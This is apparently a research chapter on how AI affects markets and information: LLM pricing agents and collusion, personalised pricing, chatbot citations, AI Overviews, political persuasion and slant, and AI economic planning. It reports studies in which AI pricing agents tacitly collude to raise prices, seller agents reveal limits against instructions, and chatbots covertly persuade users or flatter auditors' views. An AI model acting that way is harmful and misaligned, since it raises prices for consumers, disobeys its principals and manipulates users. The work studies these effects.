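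The researchers measured the outcome as

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

so that 0 means competition and 1 means the sellers do as well as a monopolist. Across a wide range of settings the programs reached 0.7 to 0.9. If one program cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, which made punishment impossible, profits fell close to the competitive level. This is good evidence that the high prices depended on a strategy and weren't just a failure to learn.

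The obvious weakness is that the programs learn slowly. With mid-range settings, they took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years for a shop that changes its prices hourly. They began raising prices much earlier, but few companies would wait even a fraction of that time.

Language models don't need this training to price above the competitive level. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for two competing sellers over 300 periods. They told each agent to maximize long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or retaliation. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. When the instructions stressed only profit, the sellers earned close to monopoly profits. Adding that lower prices usually sell more reduced prices, but they stayed above the competitive level. The finding also held for the much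 newer GPT-5.2.

Fish and colleagues also found a partial cause of the higher prices. When they rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent charged more. An owner who read the agents' instructions would have found nothing about avoiding price wars or raising prices.

### Does the collusion survive in mixed markets?

Real sellers differ from each other more than two copies of GPT-4 do. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers in a market run by agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model.

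| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on rivals' past prices than the other | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Apart from the jump with three sellers, this is reassuring. Many markets have five sellers, and few have sellers with identical goals and data.

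The results in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) are less reassuring. Lee simulated markets with four sellers, using the cheapest models from four developers. The product cost $1 to supply, the competitive price was $1.33 and the monopoly price was $2.05. Sellers had a strong incentive to cut prices, since one that dropped to $1.50 while the others stayed at $2.05 raised its profit by 70 percent. Even so, four Claude sellers captured 79 percent of the possible profit above the competitive level, four Gemini sellers captured 72 percent and four DeepSeek sellers captured 24 percent. OpenAI's model captured none because its prices drifted above even the monopoly level, which is bad for both buyers and sellers.

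So the collapse of collusion among four or five sellers may reflect DeepSeek's models more than AI agents in general. Among markets that mixed developers, only those with one seller from each of the four were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Gemini tended to pull prices up, and its rivals then priced a few cents lower and earned more than it did. An authority that fined whoever raised the price would therefore often have punished the seller that gained least.

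Prices also depend on how a company sets up its agent. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that two agents kept prices high when each saw the full price history and chose a new price every period. Agents that saw only a summary of their own results, and updated a range of possible prices every 25 periods, moved toward competitive prices. The second method is cheaper because it calls the model less often. Falling inference prices could therefore make the more collusive method affordable and raise the price of goods.

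### What the sceptics say

*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes little evidence that companies use Q-learning to set prices. It also describes research in which collusion broke down once the programs moved from their training environment to a market. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) cites a similar test, in which programs that had learned to collude with one partner faced a new one from a separate training run. On average they returned to competitive prices, apparently because each had learned the habits of a single opponent. Most of the ordinary learning programs that Bichler and colleagues tested on identical goods also ended up at competitive prices.

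The objection about speed has weakened. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that more advanced programs can learn to collude much faster than Calvano and colleagues' did, though only in some runs. The objection about unfamiliar partners largely doesn't apply to language models, since they start with general knowledge of markets and adapt as they go. But the experiments with language models share other simplifications: demand never changes much, no new seller enters, and no buyer's agent compares offers from outside the market.

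Evidence from real markets is scarcer. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. They found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This fits tacit collusion. Better forecasting is a less likely explanation because it should also help a station that adopts the software alone. Fish and colleagues cite another study, in which companies that adopted AI pricing raised their markups faster than others did, though those companies may have differed in other ways. Neither finding concerns language models.

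### Is one model a common adviser?

Competing sellers who all take pricing advice from the same consultant may coordinate without meeting. The US government accused RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords, of making this possible. RealPage gathered confidential data from competing landlords and used it to advise each of them. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes the settlement with RealPage as ending practices that aligned prices among competing landlords.

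In May 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported that a federal judge had approved RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department. RealPage may no longer use competitors' nonpublic data to recommend rents or train its models on current leases, according to *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (MLex, 2026). It also agreed to stop collecting nonpublic data through market surveys, ProPublica reported. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Fortune (2025). In *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, the law firm Taft told landlords that they could carry on mostly as before. Landlords also faced claims, and *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit* (Fowler, 2026) reported that a judge had approved a separate settlement with one of them, Greystar.

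A developer whose model sets prices for many competing shops is only partly like RealPage. That case was about pooled confidential data, and a general-purpose model doesn't need to carry one customer's figures over to another. The developer excluded the queries from Fish and colleagues' agents from training, so the agents couldn't share data that way, but they still reached high prices. Those sellers shared a way of reacting to each other. The RealPage settlement doesn't address that, and it left open whether sharing a model could be illegal on its own.

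Keppo and colleagues see their results as support for the government's case because prices fell when one seller had less data on its rivals. But the data in their experiment were past prices, which online shops publish. Limits on nonpublic data would do little in a market where an agent can read every rival's price on a web page.

Each seller also acts as an adviser alongside the developer, because it writes its agent's instructions and decides what the agent can see. Bichler and colleagues' results suggest that these choices can decide the outcome. In a 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice said "'The model did it' is not compliance," placing responsibility on the seller.

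Still, sellers can't easily control an effect they don't know about. If Lee's results carried over to real shops, four competitors that moved from DeepSeek's model to Anthropic's would go from about a quarter of the possible extra profit to more than three-quarters, perhaps without any of them intending it. A developer could test for this before each release by running the model in a simulated market. It's less clear whether the developer could fix the problem with an instruction. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to an instruction not to collude, but Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which outside enforcement reduced collusion and a prohibition alone didn't.

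### A different price for each buyer

Collusion raises the price for everyone. Personalised pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing, uses data about each buyer to charge them as much as they will pay. For example, a single shop sells headphones that cost it $80 each, and has three buyers who would pay up to $120, $105 and $90. If the shop has to charge everyone the same, its most profitable price is $105.

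| | One price of $105 | A price for each buyer |
|---|---|---|
| First buyer pays | $105 | $120 |
| Second buyer pays | $105 | $105 |
| Third buyer pays | No sale | $90 |
| Shop's profit | $50 | $75 |
| Buyers keep | $15 | $0 |

Personalised prices let the third buyer get headphones and raise the total gain from $65 to $75, but the shop takes the full $75. Competition limits how much the shop can take, because a buyer who sees a rival's $85 offer won't pay much more than that, however much the first shop knows about them.

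Shops usually have to guess what a customer would pay, but customers may tell their own agents. In Project Deal, for example, Claude asked people what they would pay. A buyer's agent could then reveal that limit to the seller. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, models acting as sellers often revealed their lowest acceptable price early on, despite instructions not to.

Richer users may pay more even when the seller has no data about them. Zhu and colleagues gave buyers' agents different budgets for the same products and told them all to get the lowest price they could. Agents with larger budgets gave in sooner and got significantly smaller discounts, though nobody had designed them to do so.

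These results all come from simulations. As a real-world example, Keppo and colleagues note that Delta Air Lines has announced that it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares. This is evidence of AI pricing, but not of personalised pricing, because an airline can change its fares constantly and still offer everyone the same fare at any moment.

Existing laws on personalised prices mostly require disclosure. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, makes sellers display a notice when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price, and EU consumer law has a similar rule. The notice warns buyers but doesn't show them what other people paid. These laws would probably also miss the effect that Zhu and colleagues found, because the personal data influenced the buyer's own agent, not the seller's algorithm. Until developers correct this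 effect, users may get a better price by telling their agents they have less to spend.

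## How do AI developers shape what people know?

In the bargaining experiments, researchers told the agents what each product was and roughly what it was worth. Real buyers have to find this out, and many now ask an AI system. People also ask these systems about news and politics, so a developer's choices can affect beliefs as well as purchases.

### From question to answer

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT to recommend headphones for under $100. OpenAI began to influence the answer when it chose the text the model learned from, and that choice depended partly on what websites let it collect. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) cites research showing that reputable news sites block AI crawlers, the programs that collect such text, several times as often as sites that publish misinformation. A developer that relied on freely available text would therefore miss much of the better reporting.

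The developer also sets rules for the model's behaviour. It teaches some in training and puts others in a system prompt, which is instructions the model reads before each conversation. Changing a system prompt takes minutes and requires no retraining. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) points out that users can't see these changes and may mistake their effects for the model's own character.

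When a user asks a question, the model decides whether to search the web and what to search for. If it searches, it opens some of the pages it finds, writes an answer and cites some of its sources. The developer's training and software influence each of these steps, including how many searches the model runs and which sites it can reach.

The model may also decline to answer. In October 2026, the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to tell people whom to vote for. When researchers reached the models behind them through an API, the interface that other companies' software uses, the models named a candidate about three-quarters of the time. The models could answer, so the refusal in the apps was a product decision.

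### What ChatGPT reads and what it cites

In May 2026 the Autorité de la concurrence asked ChatGPT and Gemini 550 shopping questions through their APIs, with web search on. Of these, 350 were requests for advice on what to buy, and 200 were follow-up requests for specific offers from French retailers. The questions covered electronics, household appliances, transport and hotels. The table shows how often ChatGPT consulted and cited some of its main sources when answering the 350 requests for advice.

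| Site | Times consulted | Times cited |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 306 | 2 |
| Wikipedia | 112 | 7 |
| TechRadar | 80 | 27 |
| Tom's Guide | 67 | 22 |
| SNCF Connect | 39 | 27 |
| YouTube | 30 | 1 |

The authority's figure of 1.0 percent for Reddit citations seems to be based on the wrong total, since 2 out of 350 is 0.6 percent. Either figure is far below 87.4 percent.

This doesn't prove that ChatGPT used Reddit without crediting it. ChatGPT may have opened a discussion and found nothing useful, or found a product there and then cited a professional review of it. But if Reddit users' opinions determined the shortlist, the buyer had no way of knowing, and no reason to wonder whether a seller had planted some of those opinions.

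Gemini relied on different sites. It consulted YouTube most often when giving advice, for 68 of the 350 questions, and the price-comparison site Idealo most often when giving prices, for 174 of the 200 follow-ups. Google owns YouTube, so this could be self-preferencing, in which a company favours its own products over those of rivals that depend on it. However, YouTube also has a great many product reviews, and Google doesn't own Idealo.

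ChatGPT often searched in English when asked questions in French, which led it to more English-language sources. This puts French reviewers at a disadvantage in their own country, though OpenAI may not have intended it.

The authority warns that its results are not statistically significant and that the apps may behave differently from the APIs. It published its questions and code so others could repeat the experiment.

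The sources an AI cites may not support its answer. States United's *AI and Elections* describes a study for the New York Times in which Google's AI-generated search summaries cited pages that didn't back up their claims between 37 and 56 percent of the time, depending on the model.

### AI Overviews and lost visitors

Google places AI summaries, which it calls AI Overviews, above the ordinary search results. By mid-2026 they appeared on about 40 percent of US searches, according to Liu. Publishers fear that people who read the summary won't visit the sites that supplied the information.

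*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked on a result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an AI overview and 15 percent of visits to those without one. The comparison can't establish that overviews caused the difference, because Google may show them mostly for questions that people can settle quickly.

Agarwal and Sen (2026) avoided this problem by running a randomised experiment, reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. A second group saw Google's normal pages. The researchers sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, but so many people dropped out that its results are only suggestive.

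In the first version of the study, searches that triggered an overview led to an average of 0.61 clicks on ordinary results when the extension hid the overview and 0.38 when it didn't, a drop of about 38 percent. Overviews appeared on about 42 percent of searches, so publishers lost roughly 10 clicks per 100 searches overall (42 × 0.23). Agarwal and Sen later revised the drop to 39.8 percent and found that overviews increased searches without any click by 34.5 percent.

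Clicks on adverts didn't change, so Google seems to have kept its advertising income from these searches while publishers lost visitors. The experiment found no difference in how long people stayed on sites, although Google had said that overviews sent sites better visitors. People who saw overviews were no more satisfied with their searches than people who didn't. The satisfaction result is weaker evidence than the fall in clicks, because a survey after two weeks could easily miss a few seconds saved on each search.

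### Who sets the price of publishers' content?

Search engines have traditionally sent publishers visitors in exchange for using their content, and AI Overviews reduce that traffic. Until 2026, a site could stay out of AI Overviews only by giving up some of its ordinary search traffic. Google therefore got the content without paying for it, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which can't offer comparable traffic, have to pay, as Liu points out.

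After an order from the UK's competition authority, Google added a setting that lets sites opt out of AI Overviews without affecting their position in ordinary search. It opened the setting to all websites on 31 August 2026. Liu looked for opt-outs among 14,871 sites that already blocked AI crawlers and so seemed the most likely to use it. A week later, AI Overviews still cited more than 99.5 percent of them, and Liu found no sign of later opt-outs through mid-November.

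Liu concludes that most sites were in AI Overviews by choice. But a site can prefer to stay while its rivals do and still wish overviews didn't exist. Suppose ten sites share the clicks from a search equally. By Agarwal and Sen's first figures, 100 searches would bring each site 6.1 clicks without an overview and 3.8 with one. If one site leaves, Google can still write the overview from the other nine, and the site that left loses the clicks from its citation. Its total would fall to about 3.5 if citations supply 8 percent of clicks. Each site therefore loses by leaving alone, even though all ten would gain if they left together.

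This makes it hard for a single publisher to demand payment. Refusing to supply AI developers can also hurt a publisher. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost traffic overall. Liu suggests collective bargaining as one remedy.

Agarwal and Sen say that large publishers can negotiate licences, in which a developer pays to use their content, but smaller ones often lack the bargaining power. They also warn that a licence fee doesn't replace the subscribers and regular readers a publisher gains from visits to its site. Licences can also strengthen the leading developers. The Autorité de la concurrence counts press partnerships among the advantages that established companies have over newcomers.

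Lost traffic matters most for articles that barely pay for themselves. Say an article costs $600 to research, earns 2 cents a visit and would have attracted 40,000 visits, for a profit of $200. If all those visits would have come from searches that now show an AI overview, and overviews cut visits by 40 percent, the article gets 24,000 visits and loses $120. A licence fee of more than $120 would make it worth producing again, but only for a publisher that can get a licence. The price of content therefore affects which articles are published, and so what people and AI systems can learn from them.

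So far, the evidence on content production is mainly about amateurs and freelancers. Liu cites a study in which photographers uploaded less after their images went into an AI training dataset. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) cites research showing that people asked fewer questions on the programming site Stack Overflow after ChatGPT appeared. But it also cites a study in which AI Overviews increased comments in Reddit communities. Overviews can apparently bring new contributors to discussion sites even while taking readers from publishers.

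### Can a conversation change political opinions?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models for nine minutes on average. The researchers told each model which side to argue. When they told it simply to be persuasive, people moved about 8 points toward its side on a 100-point scale. Telling it to provide facts and evidence raised the effect to nearly 11 points.

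The developer's training affected a model's persuasiveness more than the model's size did. Two versions of GPT-4o, similar in size but trained differently, shifted people's opinions by 8.6 and 11.8 points, while ten times as much computing power would add a predicted 1.6 points. Information about the individual user added less than one point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

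A month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's original effect remained, so a 10-point shift would have shrunk to about 4 points.

AI systems can also influence what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with professional fundraisers for the charity Save the Children and found that, about four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

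In these experiments, the researchers arranged the persuasive conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

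The hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On support for a payment of $1,500 a month, the campaign's effect amounts to 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the conversation's effect amounts to 21 points.

The hidden campaign's main problem was that the chatbot had few opportunities to promote basic income. It mentioned the policy in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never saw a mention, even though the researchers added features to encourage economic topics. The mentions were also brief.

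The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately and the hidden campaign's effect over a longer period. If opinions faded as they did in the British experiments, the open conversation's effect would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14 after a month, which is still four times the hidden campaign's effect.

Users also rated the persuasive chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it, although they didn't use it any less during the study. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to argue more openly to have much influence, and would then risk detection and lost customers. But they changed only the system prompt, and a company could also train its model to persuade.

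Their result is less reassuring about shopping. Few people raise politics with a chatbot. Conversations about elections or voting made up only about 0.5 percent of Americans' conversations with Claude in late September 2026. But someone who asks which headphones to buy is already asking for a recommendation, so a developer that wanted to favour a brand could do so in the chatbot's answer.

### Correcting beliefs and checking answers

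The same persuasive ability can make people better informed. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average, a larger effect than that of the open conversation in their own study. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas. Voters who used an AI guide based on nonpartisan data chose candidates closer to their own policy preferences than voters who used their usual sources did.

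AI search can also broaden what people read. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analysed an experiment with 37,561 readers in which the Washington Post showed some of them an AI answer above its search results. The answers spread readers' collective attention across more varied articles. All of those articles came from the Post, so the experiment can't show whether AI answers broaden the range of publishers people read.

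A single chatbot also has less influence over people who check its answers elsewhere. The French authority reports that users often use several AI agents, although the Apptopia data suggest that most people use only one app. The US Federal Trade Commission claims that consumers accept AI answers unchecked more than 90 percent of the time. The New Republic traced that figure to research by Anthropic on its own users, who may not be typical.

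Search engines also select information when they rank results, as do newspaper editors when they choose which stories to print. But a newspaper prints the same story for all its readers, so critics can read it and object. A chatbot writes a new answer for each person, so a critic who asks the same question may get a different one.

### Do the models take sides?

Most AI models lean left in political tests. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) summarises several studies. In one, 76 percent of 43 models favoured the Democrat in the 2024 US presidential race. In another, leading models were tested on 2,500 political statements and all scored left of centre, with Claude Opus 4 closest to neutral. The evidence on Grok is mixed, according to *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which cites one study that places it with the left-leaning majority and another that found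 it the only right-leaning model among eight.

Tests of political bias in AI models may partly measure how the models adjust their answers to whoever seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models and attributed some of their apparent slant to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear. A model that gives a researcher left-leaning answers may give a conservative user different ones.

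In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 US races, three times per race, and told them to name one candidate. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, reports that out of 1,437 answers each, GPT refused 313 times and Grok 375 times. When they chose a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat 97.4 percent of the time and Grok chose the Republican 91.7 percent of the time.

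A model that only slightly favours one party may choose it nearly every time if it has to choose in every race, so such lopsided results needn't mean that either model has a strong preference. According to Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT, but Convovo's leader, Tapan Parikh, said that simple prompts could get the apps to make largely similar recommendations.

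Much of Grok's preference may come from what it finds online. When Convovo listed the candidates and switched off web search, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. Convovo changed both the question and the access to search, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok drew on conservative sources, and that the researchers found extra instructions, invisible to users, in some of its queries.

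### When an owner wants different answers

Elon Musk's changes to Grok are the clearest case of an owner trying to alter a model's politics. When a user asked Grok in 2025 to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix" this by morning, and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates, which is closer to Musk's view (WVPE, *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself*, 2025).

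The New York Times tested such changes by asking Grok 41 political questions under the different system prompts xAI had used over time. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes one result. In May, Grok did not say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Musk later accused it of "parroting legacy media", and xAI instructed it to be politically incorrect. With the July prompt, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violence.

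By 11 July, the changes to Grok's instructions had moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData (2025). A version for businesses, without these instructions, gave more neutral answers. The instructions were therefore a cause of the slant, but they gave Musk only rough control over it.

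Changes to Grok's prompt have had embarrassing side effects. Grok praised Hitler after xAI told it to be politically incorrect, and the company apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction. Two months earlier, an employee had added a claim about "white genocide" in South Africa to the prompt without permission. Grok then raised the subject in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and xAI quickly removed the claim. People noticed these changes because they were crude, so we can infer little from them about how often developers make subtler ones.

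### Steering or side effect?

Deliberate steering would leave three traces: someone decided to change the model, its answers changed as a result, and the change suited whoever made the decision. The Grok case has all three. Musk announced what he wanted, and the New York Times could compare Grok's answers to the same questions under different prompts.

An answer that suits an AI system's owner doesn't prove that the owner asked for it. Soon after its release in July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. According to Briefly's *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views*, the programmer Simon Willison suggested that nobody had told it to do this, and that it had inferred from Musk's ownership of xAI that his opinions were relevant. xAI then added an instruction not to base answers on Musk's stated beliefs.

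Side effects can even go against an owner's politics. Miyazaki and Hall asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to recommend parties to invented Japanese voters. Stanford APARC reports that letting a model search X, Musk's social network, made its recommendations more left-leaning. Models also read the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper and classified it as ordinary news media. A model's political advice can therefore depend on which publishers let AI systems read their articles, whatever the developer intends.

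A researcher could separate some of these causes by asking the model the same questions with and without the system prompt, and with and without web search. A slant that appears only with the prompt comes from the developer's instructions. One that appears only with search probably comes from the sources, though the researcher would also need to check whether the developer had chosen which sites the model could reach. A slant that appears in every version probably comes from training, and outsiders would need the developer's records to find out whether anyone intended it.

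Regular audits could also catch changes that a developer doesn't announce. Velez and colleagues argue that hidden persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, where outsiders can find it. *Don't Change My View* (2025) proposes a method for detecting ideological steering and applies it to Grok 4's real system prompt. But an audit has to compare answers to different kinds of users. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot argued for basic income with people who opposed it and against it with people who supported it, so an auditor who averaged all the answers could have found the chatbot fairly balanced.

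## Could AI do the coordinating work of market prices?

Buyers and sellers also get information from prices. When the wholesale price of headphones goes up, a shop learns that they have become scarcer and orders fewer, even if it doesn't know that a factory has closed. Economists have argued for a century about whether a central planner could coordinate production without market prices. AI has revived the argument because it can process far more information than any planning office. The question concerns AI developers as well as governments, because a company whose agents chose most of what people bought would be doing some of the planning.

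### The socialist calculation debate

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises considered a state that owned every factory, mine and machine. Its citizens could still swap cigars for cigarettes, so consumer goods could have prices, but machines and coal would have none because nobody could buy or sell them. The planners might know they wanted 1,000 hectolitres of wine, but they couldn't work out the cheapest way to make it, or whether to get power from a river or a bigger coal mine. Each option uses different amounts of labour, steel and time, and people need prices to add these up in a single unit.

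In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that planners could find the right prices by trial and error. A planning board would pick a price for each production good and tell factory managers to keep their costs as low as possible at those prices. It would then raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything in surplus.

Suppose that at a price of *p* dollars, factories want 300 − 2*p* thousand electric motors and motor makers supply *p* thousand. At $80 there is a shortage of 60,000. If the board adds 25 cents to the price for every thousand motors of shortage, the price rises to $95, then $98.75, and settles at $100, where supply matches demand. If the board changes the price by $1 per thousand instead, the price jumps to $140, falls to $20 and then swings more and more widely. Lange assumed that the price would settle.

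Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that central planners would never have the facts they needed. Much useful knowledge is about particular circumstances, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. The people on the spot have this knowledge, and it soon goes out of date. Statistics can't convey it to a central office, because they lump together things that differ in place and quality.

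Hayek used tin to show how prices coordinate people. If a mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises, and people all over the world use less of it or switch to substitutes. Hardly any of them know the cause, and they don't need to. Hayek claimed only that these adjustments go in the right direction, not that they are perfect.

### What faster computers can solve

Lange returned to the subject in an essay published in 1967. Critics had said that nobody could solve so many equations, and he now answered that a computer could do it in less than a second. He also thought that markets were slow, prone to booms and slumps, and liable to enrich some people and hurt others before prices reached the right level.

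But Lange still saw a role for markets. He accepted that some problems would be too complex or too expensive for any computer to solve, and that a computer's forecasts would have to be confirmed in the market for consumer goods. He thought computers would be most useful for long-term investment, where today's prices are a poor guide because the investment itself will change them.

The arithmetic is much less of an obstacle now. In a foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, the former Soviet economist Yuri Maltsev wrote that the Soviet government set 22 million prices. A phone could now store that list. Maltsev also repeated a colleague's joke that a complete plan for the next year would be ready in 30,000 years, and added that even that much computer time wouldn't have made the system work.

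Solving the equations is a different problem from finding the numbers to put into them. *The Unjustified Shift in the Debate Toward Statics* (2014), written from the viewpoint of Mises's Austrian school, criticizes Lange's side for using the mathematics to avoid the question of how planners would get their information. *Oskar Lange and the Competitive Solution* (2014) goes further and argues that without private ownership and the freedom to start a business, people can't create the information at all.

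For example, few headphone buyers know before they shop that a pair is worth $120 to them. They work that out by comparing the headphones with other things they could buy for the money. Similarly, a shop discovers how cheaply it can get headphones by trying new suppliers, which it does because it would keep the savings. A planner who surveyed the same people would get guesses, or lies from managers who wanted targets that were easy to meet.

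AI weakens Hayek's point about statistics. A language model can read millions of individual messages without reducing them to averages, and AI developers already have their users' shopping conversations. A model can also predict many choices from past ones. But those predictions will go out of date unless people keep making real choices with their own money, and they are least reliable for products that don't exist yet. Lange himself observed that the television industry created the demand for televisions.

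To plan an economy, an AI would only need to do better than real, imperfect markets. The philosophers Robson and Tosi set too high a standard in *AI and Political Economy*. They argue that AI will never be able to plan an economy because it would need to follow the changing thoughts of everyone in the world and predict other AI systems that were trying to predict it. But markets don't follow everyone's thoughts either, and human traders also have to guess what other traders will do.

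Robson and Tosi are more convincing when they warn that an AI planner might not be neutral, and that politicians might promise AI planning out of self-interest. A bias that costs one shopper a few dollars would do far more damage in a system that allocated a country's steel.

### Why AI might favour large companies

Large companies already plan centrally, and *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI will lead to more central planning. The paper models whether a company's headquarters or its local managers should own its assets, such as the premises and ovens of a café chain. A manager who owns her café has a stronger reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she could still use that knowledge if she fell out with headquarters. If she can't pass the knowledge on, the café is useless to headquarters without her, and in the model she should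 own it. This restates Hayek's conclusion in terms of incentives.

AI changes the result if it can copy what the manager knows, for example from sales records or by observing how experts work. Headquarters can then own both the café and the knowledge. With two cafés, central ownership is certain to be more efficient if

λ > 1 + 3α

where λ is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the cafés, and α is the fraction of that effort's uncoordinated value that she could get without headquarters. If α is 0.2, coordination has to make her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

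Headquarters also has to keep track of all the cafés. If it can handle only *K* out of *N*, the condition becomes

λ > (*N* ÷ *K*) × [1 + α(*N* + 1) ÷ (*N* − 1)]

For a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.2, λ must exceed 12 if headquarters can follow 10 cafés, 2.4 if it can follow 50, and 1.2 if it can follow all 100. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise *K*, and predict larger companies, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

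The chapter's evidence comes mostly from retail. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest US retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. Other studies cited in the chapter found that companies that invested heavily in information technology grew, mainly in sales rather than staff.

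This fits the predictions, but it is weak evidence about advanced AI, which didn't exist for most of the period. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves mention another cause, the spread of private-equity firms that buy and combine small businesses. In their one AI example, Anthropic let a model run an online shop, and the model lost money and made some absurdly bad decisions.

Walmart plans with prices that it gets from markets in goods, land and labour, so its success does not show that central planning could replace markets. Mises had made a similar argument about state-owned companies in market economies. He thought they could calculate their costs only because the businesses around them still traded at market prices.

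The same technology could also help small businesses. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that if AI can copy a manager's knowledge to headquarters, it can also copy headquarters' expertise to the manager, although they think central control will still have the advantage where coordination matters most. They expect people to handle rare cases better than AI for some time, and note that laws or public preferences may keep some decisions local. They warn that workers may have less reason to acquire skills if decisions move to the centre. This could undermine the system, which still needs people to notice when a neighbourhood's tastes change.

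### Why AI might favour small traders

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase explained why companies exist. Using a market has costs, such as finding a supplier, negotiating, writing a contract and checking the work, and a company avoids some of them by doing the job itself. *The Coasean Singularity*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, argues that AI agents could do these tasks very cheaply. People might then make deals that aren't worth the trouble today, and their agents might negotiate with a seller's agent without going through Amazon or Walmart.

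Both chapters could be right about costs and still reach different conclusions about companies. Suppose it costs a business $300 a job to find and supervise a freelance designer, and $200 to manage one on its staff. If AI cuts the first cost to $50 but not the second, the business will use freelancers. If AI also cuts the cost of managing staff to $20, the business will keep the designer on staff. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which falling costs inside companies cause a sudden shift from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate in many industries.

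For consumers, much depends on whose agent they use. Shahidi and colleagues compare a shopping platform's own agent to the shoes that a bowling alley lends its customers. The agent works well on that platform, but it can't be used elsewhere and may steer people toward what the platform wants to sell. An agent that users bring with them can compare platforms, although a platform may block it. One co-author was working for Amazon, which, if anything, makes the chapter's warnings about platforms more credible.

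Even an agent that people bring with them comes from some company, so someone who stops depending on Amazon may start to depend on OpenAI or Meta instead. Shahidi and colleagues think that if successful agent providers have to build their own models, the market for agents will probably be about as concentrated as the market for models.

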